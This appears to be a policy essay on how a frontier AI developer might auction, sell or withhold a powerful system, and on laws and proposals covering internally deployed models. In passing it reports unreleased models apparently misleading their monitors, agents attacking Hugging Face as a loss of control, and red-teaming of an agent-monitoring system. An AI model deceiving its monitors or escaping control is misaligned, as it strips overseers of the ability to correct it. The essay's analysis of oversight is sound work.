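*R* = Σ*ᵢ* α*ⁱ* + max{0, max*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ* − Σ*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* α*ᵢⱼ*)}.

The sum in the formula is the total the seller collects by charging each buyer an amount equal to the loss it fears most. The rest of the formula adds money only if some buyer would gain more from owning the system than all the others together would lose. In the example, the seller gets 15 + 15 + max{0, 10 − 15} = 30 without selling the system. If each company would gain 20 instead of 10, the seller would sell and get 30 + 5 = 35.

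A seller that cares only about money would therefore withhold a system whose sale would do more harm than good. That is the right outcome for the world, but most people would consider it extortion to take payment for withholding the system.

The result is less comforting when buyers have private information. In an example worked out by Jehiel and colleagues, each of two buyers privately knows its own gain from winning and the harm its win would do to the other, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The seller does best by selling only to a buyer whose gain is at least 0.75. If losers suffered no harm, the threshold would be 0.5. The higher threshold means a sale happens in 44% of cases instead of 75%. But every buyer pays at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning, and the seller earns 1.11 on average, more than the object could be worth to any buyer.

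However, the seller can't tell which buyers would do the most harm. A dangerous buyer has no reason to admit it, so the seller can choose only by the gains that buyers report. If one of two buyers would gain 0.8 and do harm of 1, and the other would gain less than 0.8, the seller sells to the dangerous buyer, for a net loss of 0.2.

### Would anyone believe the seller?

The figure of 30 depends on the developer keeping its word. Its threat to sell is credible in this example because selling brings in money. Under the paper's rules, a company that takes part alone pays about 10 for the system because it has no rival bidder. If the developer held an ordinary auction instead, the company that had refused to pay would still end up at −15.

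The promise not to sell is much harder to believe. After collecting 15 from each company, the developer could hold an auction and earn another 25. If the companies expect this, they won't pay for the promise, and the developer can only hold the ordinary auction. Jehiel and colleagues assume full commitment, as most work on auction design does, and acknowledge that the analysis is more complicated without it.

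Ukraine could make its promise believable by dismantling the missiles. According to the paper, it received hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid in 1994, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts. Extortion is only part of the explanation, since maintaining the arsenal would have cost more than $5 billion a year. The paper claims only that its model adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy. Ukraine also got a Russian promise to respect its borders, which Russia broke in 2014. A seller that has destroyed its asset can't threaten to sell it later if the buyers break the deal.

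A developer can't destroy its system as convincingly as Ukraine destroyed its missiles, because inspectors can count missile silos but can't prove that no copy of a file exists.

Because the system is easy to copy, the developer may also want to sell it differently. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller has one object and can sell it to only one buyer. Suppose instead that the developer can sell to both companies, and that their advantages cancel out if both have the system, so each has a payoff of zero before payment. A company whose rival has a copy would lose 15 by going without one, so it will pay up to 15 for its own. The developer can therefore earn 30 by selling to both. That is as much as it could earn by selling to neither, and it doesn't have to convince anyone that it will hold the system back.

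In *War profiteering*, Vesperoni (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about an arms dealer who can supply both sides of a conflict. Selling to both is always the dealer's best choice if the buyers' shares of the disputed resources add up to the whole, but not necessarily if the conflict destroys some of those resources. For an AI developer, arming both sides is probably a more realistic way to profit from fear than taking money to arm neither.

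The buyers could protect themselves by agreeing not to buy. In the paper's model, such a boycott collapses unless the buyers can pay one another, because either can break it and get the object for slightly less than it is worth. But the gain from cheating is tiny and the harm to the other buyer is large, so a modest payment between them could sustain the boycott. Two governments might manage such an arrangement, but two companies that tried it could be breaking competition law.

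Buyers in the model can only accept or refuse an offer, while a real government can also coerce the seller. The United States has ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its AI models, and The Information has reported that a Pentagon official threatened to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate. An American developer therefore probably couldn't hold a free auction among governments. Its own government could block a foreign sale, and might then offer much less than the foreign bidder would have paid.

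### The reported "countries plan"

In spring 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman described discussions at OpenAI of something close to such an auction. According to PC Gamer's summary of the article, *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the idea was to make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* dates the discussions to 2017.

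Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, called the idea "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and added that it made refusing to pay "kind of dangerous". This is very close to the logic of the auction model, in which buyers pay because they fear what happens if someone else does.

OpenAI denies that anyone took such a plan seriously. It says people discussed, at a high level, possible frameworks for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says the plan was real, citing documents it reviewed from the time. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also discussed the plan as a national security concern on a podcast for the legal site Lawfare (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

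In *Puppet Masters*, Al-Sibai reported an earlier account from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan to sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Some of his sources may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so his account adds little independent support.

OpenAI had no AGI to sell in 2017, and by both sides' accounts nothing came of the idea. According to Futurism, the company dropped it after some employees threatened to quit. Staff can block such a sale while the company depends on them, because a buyer would want their knowledge as well as the weights. They would have less influence if the system already did most of their work.

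### Who ends up with the system

An auction can put careful bidders at a disadvantage. In the example with two companies, a bidder that planned to spend 3 on safety would gain 7 from the system instead of 10. The most it would pay would fall from 25 to 22, and its less careful rival would win.

Fear can have the opposite effect. A careful company that expected to lose 20 if its reckless rival won would bid up to 27 and win. But that fear also gives the seller a reason to invite the most frightening bidder it can find, because in the auction model the seller's best threat against a buyer that refuses to pay is to sell to whoever would hurt that buyer most. A developer following this strategy would want a hostile government or an aggressive competitor to take part even if it hoped someone else would win, and sometimes the bidder it invited as a threat would make the highest bid.

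If the developer sells the weights, it can do little to enforce its safeguards afterwards. The contract might require the buyer to keep the system from helping with weapons, but the buyer could retrain it within days to remove that restriction, and the developer might never know. A court could award damages if someone found out, but damages would be a poor remedy for a stolen election or an epidemic.

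The buyer may also fail to learn what is wrong with the system. Managers seeking a high price would have a reason to play down their staff's disagreement about its safety, and the buyer's engineers would have to rediscover the faults under pressure to justify the purchase. If the buyer acquired the whole company instead, the worried staff would at least come with the system.

Losing bidders have strong reasons to interfere. In the original example, the loser is 15 worse off than before the auction. If it could spend 3 on theft or sabotage with a 50% chance of undoing that loss, it would be 4.5 better off on average than if it did nothing. A real attacker would also have to consider retaliation, but it would know from the auction who has the system and roughly when the weights will move. If governments were bidding for something they thought could decide a war, the loser might consider a military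 strike.

### The case for selling anyway

A sale can also move a system to a safer owner. A small developer with weak security and no money for careful testing may be a worse owner than a large company or a democratic government. A rich buyer may not be careful, but it can afford guards, monitoring and outside tests.

The developer could make the race less dangerous by selling the whole company to its closest rival. Suppose that rival is three months behind the developer and the next competitor is nine months behind. The combined company could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, while the developer alone would be caught after three. This benefit would disappear if the new owners used the lead to move faster. The merger would also leave fewer independent companies able to check one another, and a smaller group of executives would control the best system.

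A developer that wants revenue without choosing a single winner can set a fixed price and sell access to every buyer that passes its checks. Anthropic sells Mythos in roughly this way to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. If the developer in the auction example sold access to both companies for 2 each, and their advantages cancelled out, each company would end up at −2 instead of −15. The developer would collect 4 instead of 30, so a developer interested only in money wouldn't sell this way unless it worried about its reputation or the law.

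Vetting requires somebody to decide who is trustworthy, and a developer may be tempted to fail its competitors. Organisations that don't pass are still shut out, which matters most if they include a powerful foreign government.

Countries could also share a system through a joint organisation. According to the business site Inc. Russia, another outcome Altman described to his staff was a body that brings the leading laboratories together and supplies models to its member countries. Members would have less reason to fear one another's access, but the organisation would have to protect the weights while employing people from countries that spy on each other.

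### Selling shares in the developer instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He presents this mainly as an alternative to nationalisation, but it is also an alternative to auctioning the system. The developer would keep the weights, and thousands of investors would own small parts of the company instead of one buyer owning the system.

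In his example, a listed American company encourages foreign governments and their citizens to invest, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The company might reserve shares with far more votes than the others for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common set of rules on AI. The American government would still regulate the company and could stop it from deploying an unsafe product, but would promise not to seize it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

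Bostrom wants more than a promise, because a company that became enormously rich or important to national security would be a tempting target for seizure. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval. This would make seizure much less attractive, but it would also let a group of foreign governments switch off American infrastructure during a dispute, which the US government would be very unlikely to accept.

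He argues that his plan would share the benefits more widely than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because about 96% of the world's people would own nothing. This is a fair point against people who call nationalisation democratic, but both distributions are extremely unequal. Founders and early investors also own much of a typical AI company, so its ownership could be more concentrated than share ownership in general.

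The plan could reduce the fear that drives the bidding in the auction example, though perhaps not by much. If the losing company was entitled to 20% of the winner's gain of 10, it would get back 2 and still be 13 worse off. Shares can make up for lost profits if they pay enough, but they would do little to reassure a government that expects a rival's AI to defeat its army. Bostrom accepts that powers such as China would probably continue their own projects, and claims only that the chance to invest might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

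Even a modest effect could be useful, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster became much less likely when the teams cared less about who won. But owning a stake would reassure foreign investors only if they trusted the host government to respect their rights. The June order barring foreigners from Anthropic's models gave them reason to doubt that the US government would let them influence such a company.

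Bostrom thinks the world already roughly resembles his model, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November moved it slightly closer. Being listed doesn't make a developer careful, since shareholders may want faster releases and higher profits. Bostrom's plan relies on governments to set safety rules, but he warns that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests that officials might then have to work inside the company.

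## Laws and proposals on undisclosed and withheld systems

Most safety rules for AI don't apply until a company gives outsiders access to a model. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it, and that the danger comes from customers using it. Duties tied to release therefore don't apply to a developer that uses its system only for its own work.

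The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without meeting federal testing requirements. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could run such a system internally for years without breaking the ban. Officials could also demand the code, training data and weights of any developer the bill covers, but they would first have to know which developers to ask.

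A rule that covers internal use has to specify when a company must reassess its system. Each new version of a public model is a natural time to test it, but staff can retrain an internal system every day and keep giving it new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and changes it daily throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company does not have to report anything if each change is too small to matter under its own criteria.

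### Three state laws

California acted first with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they review those risks before using a model inside the company "extensively", a term the law doesn't define.

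Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking them independently. If the developer in the imagined case started using its system the day after filing one summary, the next would be due about when its rival caught up.

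A well-funded company that sells nothing could avoid the summaries because its revenue would be below the $500 million threshold. This is a serious gap, since outsiders know least about a project with no products. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, on whether to update these definitions.

New York's RAISE Act repeats most of California's wording, but developers need the state's agreement to use any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Officials will learn from the register which companies to question, but not what systems those companies have.

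Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says it is the only American AI law to require outside audits, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that these don't begin until 2028.

| Law | In force from | Report on internal use | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Outside audit |
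|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Confidential, normally quarterly | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Confidential, normally quarterly | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Confidential, normally quarterly | 72 hours | Annual |

In early December 2026, therefore, only California could enforce its law.

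California and New York define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition includes harm on a catastrophic scale, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If unreleased models have been misleading their monitors, as Mills's sources said, their developers may have had a duty to report it. California's law may not have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known loss of control of the year. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

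SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate; the law doesn't mention journalists. If they show that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Staff who tested the imagined developer's system for dangers would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed unexplained work on the company's chips might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

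The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could instead stop a company from releasing products until its internal use complies. That would seriously threaten Anthropic or OpenAI, but not a company that has no products to sell.

### SB 53 and the four options

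SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys the model. A restricted release like Project Glasswing requires a report because the partners use the model. A developer that announces only a system's results does not have to publish one, and a developer that delays release and runs copies internally only has to send the state its confidential summaries.

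Selling the weights also counts as deployment, since the buyer can use and copy them. A secret exclusive sale would appear to be illegal unless the developer published a report. The developer could redact trade secrets and details that affect national security. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a sale to the Pentagon might stay secret if the contract required it. Selling the whole company may not count as deployment, because the model would remain with its developer.

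The law mostly doesn't cover covert deployment, partly because a developer that uses its model to run false accounts on a forum hasn't given anyone else the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Cyberattacks and crimes such as theft count only if the system acts without meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition wouldn't cover an executive who personally directed a system to hack a rival. Other laws against hacking, fraud and election interference would still apply, but someone would have to discover what the executive had done.

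### Whether European law covers internal use

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies a year later for breaching them. The Act doesn't say plainly whether these duties cover a model that never leaves its developer. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the question open but argues that the duties usually cover such models.

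The dispute arises because the Act treats AI models differently from the systems built around them. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model it never sells. Apollo's answer relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. To do AI research, a model needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's computers, which almost certainly make it part of a system.

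The same recital weakens this argument, though, because under it the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Regulators could reply that building the next commercial model is essential to a developer's products. That reply is less convincing if the developer plans to keep the next model internal too.

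The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo reads this exemption narrowly, as covering a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks but not one that helps design a commercial successor. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service, and a company might claim that its system was still being tested while thousands of copies were doing useful work.

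All four of Apollo's arguments for applying the Act depend on some connection to the EU, such as staff there using the system or its output. The Act might therefore not apply if an American developer kept the system, its users and everything they produced in California.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers that sign it can meet their duties. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For an internal system, the regulator may see only a general description of the company's safety process.

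### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the American government began to control access to particular models. President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a voluntary scheme, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

On June 12 the Commerce Department issued a compulsory export control order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that the department did not define its national security concerns. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations, and Fable 5 returned soon afterwards.

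OpenAI also limited its launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, and gave officials the details of its vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step but warned that making them permanent would keep useful tools from businesses, cybersecurity workers and foreign partners.

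American officials say they want early access so they can find threats, such as cyberattacks and military misuse, before a model spreads widely. This aim is reasonable because intelligence agencies may know that a customer is a front for a foreign government, and a developer that profits from every sale may not check its customers carefully.

Altman's objection is strongest when officials reject customers for reasons other than a specific threat. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the government while it needed permission to restore its products, and officials with that power could punish a critic or reward a friend. Officials also use the technology themselves, and Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The government could answer part of the objection by publishing the conditions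 customers must meet and letting a court review refusals.

These controls would do little about a system the developer doesn't plan to release. The 30-day scheme is voluntary and applies before a release, so a developer could keep a model in-house without offering it to the government. The June order may encourage developers to keep their best models for research, because they have seen a competitor lose its two best products within days of launch.

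### Six proposals

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report regularly on the models they use internally. Amodei wants a law that requires embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and Patel would require public release during the wait. OpenAI's leaders favour common limits agreed between companies. Lifland (2026), who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, calls for a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

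| Proposal | Announcement | Delay with internal replication | Covert deployment | Exclusive sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Add details of how staff use the system | Reveal that a stronger internal system exists | Help only if the developer admits what it is doing | Cover the seller, but the buyer only if it must report too |
| Embedded evaluators | Can check the developer's claims | Can watch internal use as it happens | Might notice unexplained work or missing records | Might learn of the sale, but can't follow the weights to the buyer |
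| Waiting period | Doesn't affect the launch | Postpones work on a successor | Has no effect unless the covert work is AI research | Delays the buyer's AI research if the law covers the buyer |
| Public release first | Makes release a condition of building a successor | Ends long secret use for AI research | Doesn't stop covert use of a public model | Stops a sole buyer from using the system to build a successor |
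| Common limits | Restrict how capable an announced system can be | Restrict what companies build or use internally | Restrict the system's abilities but not its use | Don't bind a buyer outside the agreement |
| Pause in AI research | Leaves existing systems available | Stops copies from building a successor | Leaves existing systems usable | Makes an existing system more valuable |

### Reports and inspectors

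Charnock and colleagues focus on the work a model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining a company's main computer systems. The reports they propose would include models that customers can also use. Developers would describe each model's abilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change.

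The proposal prioritises four questions: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, what worrying behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A fall in that share would be an early sign that a company was approaching full recursive self-improvement.

The comparison between internal and public models is the answer that would most help anyone, including rivals, work out who is ahead. Charnock and colleagues accept that publicly reporting a large shift of computing power towards internal research could make competitors hurry, and suggest giving such figures to regulators in confidence. In the imagined case, the developer could likewise tell the government about its three-month lead without telling its rival.

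Companies might also lie. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak because a false report leaves a record that others can use later. This argument is persuasive for a company that expects to face the same regulator for decades, but less so for one that thinks it will soon be too powerful to punish. A company can also comply with the law only formally, without lying. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

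Inspectors inside the company could check some of what it reports. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at the facilities it oversees. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has since studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

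The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that Amodei wants embedded evaluators to work somewhat like bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but a company that invites evaluators in can end their access if they annoy it. A legal right of access would prevent that. The evaluators might still not notice a few executives misusing the system, but they would be better placed to notice than anyone who only read the company's reports.

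Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This could give audits the "teeth" that thezvi says they may lack. It would also give officials enormous power over private companies, and the June order shows that they might not explain how they use it. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing these risks is immature, but he would rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

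Congress could also weaken oversight by replacing SB 53's duties with milder ones, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Amodei writes in his essay that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. However, Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. DLA Piper describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

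### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Safety work could go ahead, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

A waiting period delays a developer more the faster the new model would make its research. Suppose the new model would double the speed the developer reaches with the old one. In a 90-day wait, the developer makes three months of progress instead of six, which puts it about a month and a half behind where it would have been. If the new model would make research 5.5 times as fast, the developer loses 13.5 months of progress at the old speed and ends up nearly two and a half months behind. Each later model brings another wait, so the delays add up.

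Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate the total effect of a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027. In the median estimates, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group generously assumed that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

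Amodei's rule applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could improve its system in small steps and claim that none of them was significant. Regulators could respond by measuring progress from the last model that had completed a wait, so that small gains would add up and eventually trigger another wait.

If the law bound both companies in the imagined case, the leader would keep its three-month lead. It would begin using its system to develop a successor just as the rival finished a comparable system, but the rival would then have to wait too. If only the leader had to wait, both companies could start on the same day and the lead would be gone.

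This helps explain why Anthropic chose only 14 days for its voluntary trial. Diario TI reports that Amodei admits this is much less than he wants the law to require. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to 14 days until AI had automated most work would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company's six-week delay to pretraining received more attention, but the group estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research on existing models continues.

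### Public release as a condition

Patel wants to require at least 90 days of public use. He thinks this would help researchers find faults in a model's behaviour, alert people and governments to what AI can do, and stop one company from pulling far ahead in secret.

Even if Fable 5, released in June, counted as the public version of Mythos Preview, Patel's rule would have kept Mythos Preview out of Anthropic's AI research until September, more than six months after staff first had it.

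A developer could try to satisfy the rule with a release in name only, by charging a prohibitive price or allowing each customer only a few questions a day. To prevent this, the law would need to set a minimum number of users and limit how much weaker the public version could be. The second limit is hard to write because Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, the ability that matters most here.

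The rule could also make releases more dangerous. Every month spent on safeguards against misuse would delay the company's research as well as its sales, so managers might declare the safeguards ready too early. But they would have a much stronger reason to pay for good ones. Public release would also let foreign rivals train their models on the system's answers, even if the system refused to help with AI research directly.

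Government control over access could conflict with Patel's rule. If an order like the one in June interrupted the 90 days, a developer forbidden to release its current model might also be unable to start on its next one, so officials could halt a company's research without saying so.

### Limits agreed between companies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different plan within hours of Amodei's essay. According to Diario TI, the plan calls for companies to agree on common standards for limiting superintelligence and gives the government no specific role.

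Applying the same limits to different AI systems requires a common way to measure their capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, and lower scores are better. Amodei welcomed the proposal as a step towards a shared measure of capability.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and allows comparisons between models from different companies, provided the companies use the same text and adjust for how each model divides it into tokens. But it would miss some of the most important progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more dangerous system. Each company would also be measuring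 its own secret models unless outsiders could run the test.

An agreement between companies could take effect sooner than a law, but any company could leave it, and a new competitor might never join. Regulators might also treat an agreement to restrict products as a breach of competition law.

Amodei prefers that a government agency block models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would directly restrict how many copies and experiments a developer could run. Officials can count chips more easily than judge whether a system is safe, but they would still have to find out which chips were being used for research.

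### A pause and an agreement with other countries

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China it was serious and negotiate an international slowdown. If China was still determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland also worries about China, but he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead, so he concludes that the United States needs an agreement. If one or two years of extra safety work were enough, a domestic slowdown like the one Amodei wants would be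 much easier to defend.

Goldstein doubts that an agreement is within reach. He cites Anthropic's warnings that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that any developer that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Earlier arms control agreements took decades to build inspections and trust. He also expects China to show interest in safety mainly to reduce the American advantage, and notes that the Anthropic report he discusses never mentions China.

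These are strong reasons not to expect a quick agreement, but they apply less to a short pause among American companies. Congress could require one and send inspectors without waiting for China. The pause might reduce the American lead, and officials would have to decide beforehand how much of it they were willing to lose.

A pause in research could also make a hidden system more valuable. In the imagined case, the rival was three months from finishing a comparable system. If both companies had to stop research now, the rival would never finish, and the developer could keep using its system covertly or sell it to a buyer who knew that nobody else could catch up. Each company would therefore need to tell inspectors about its best internal system before the pause began.
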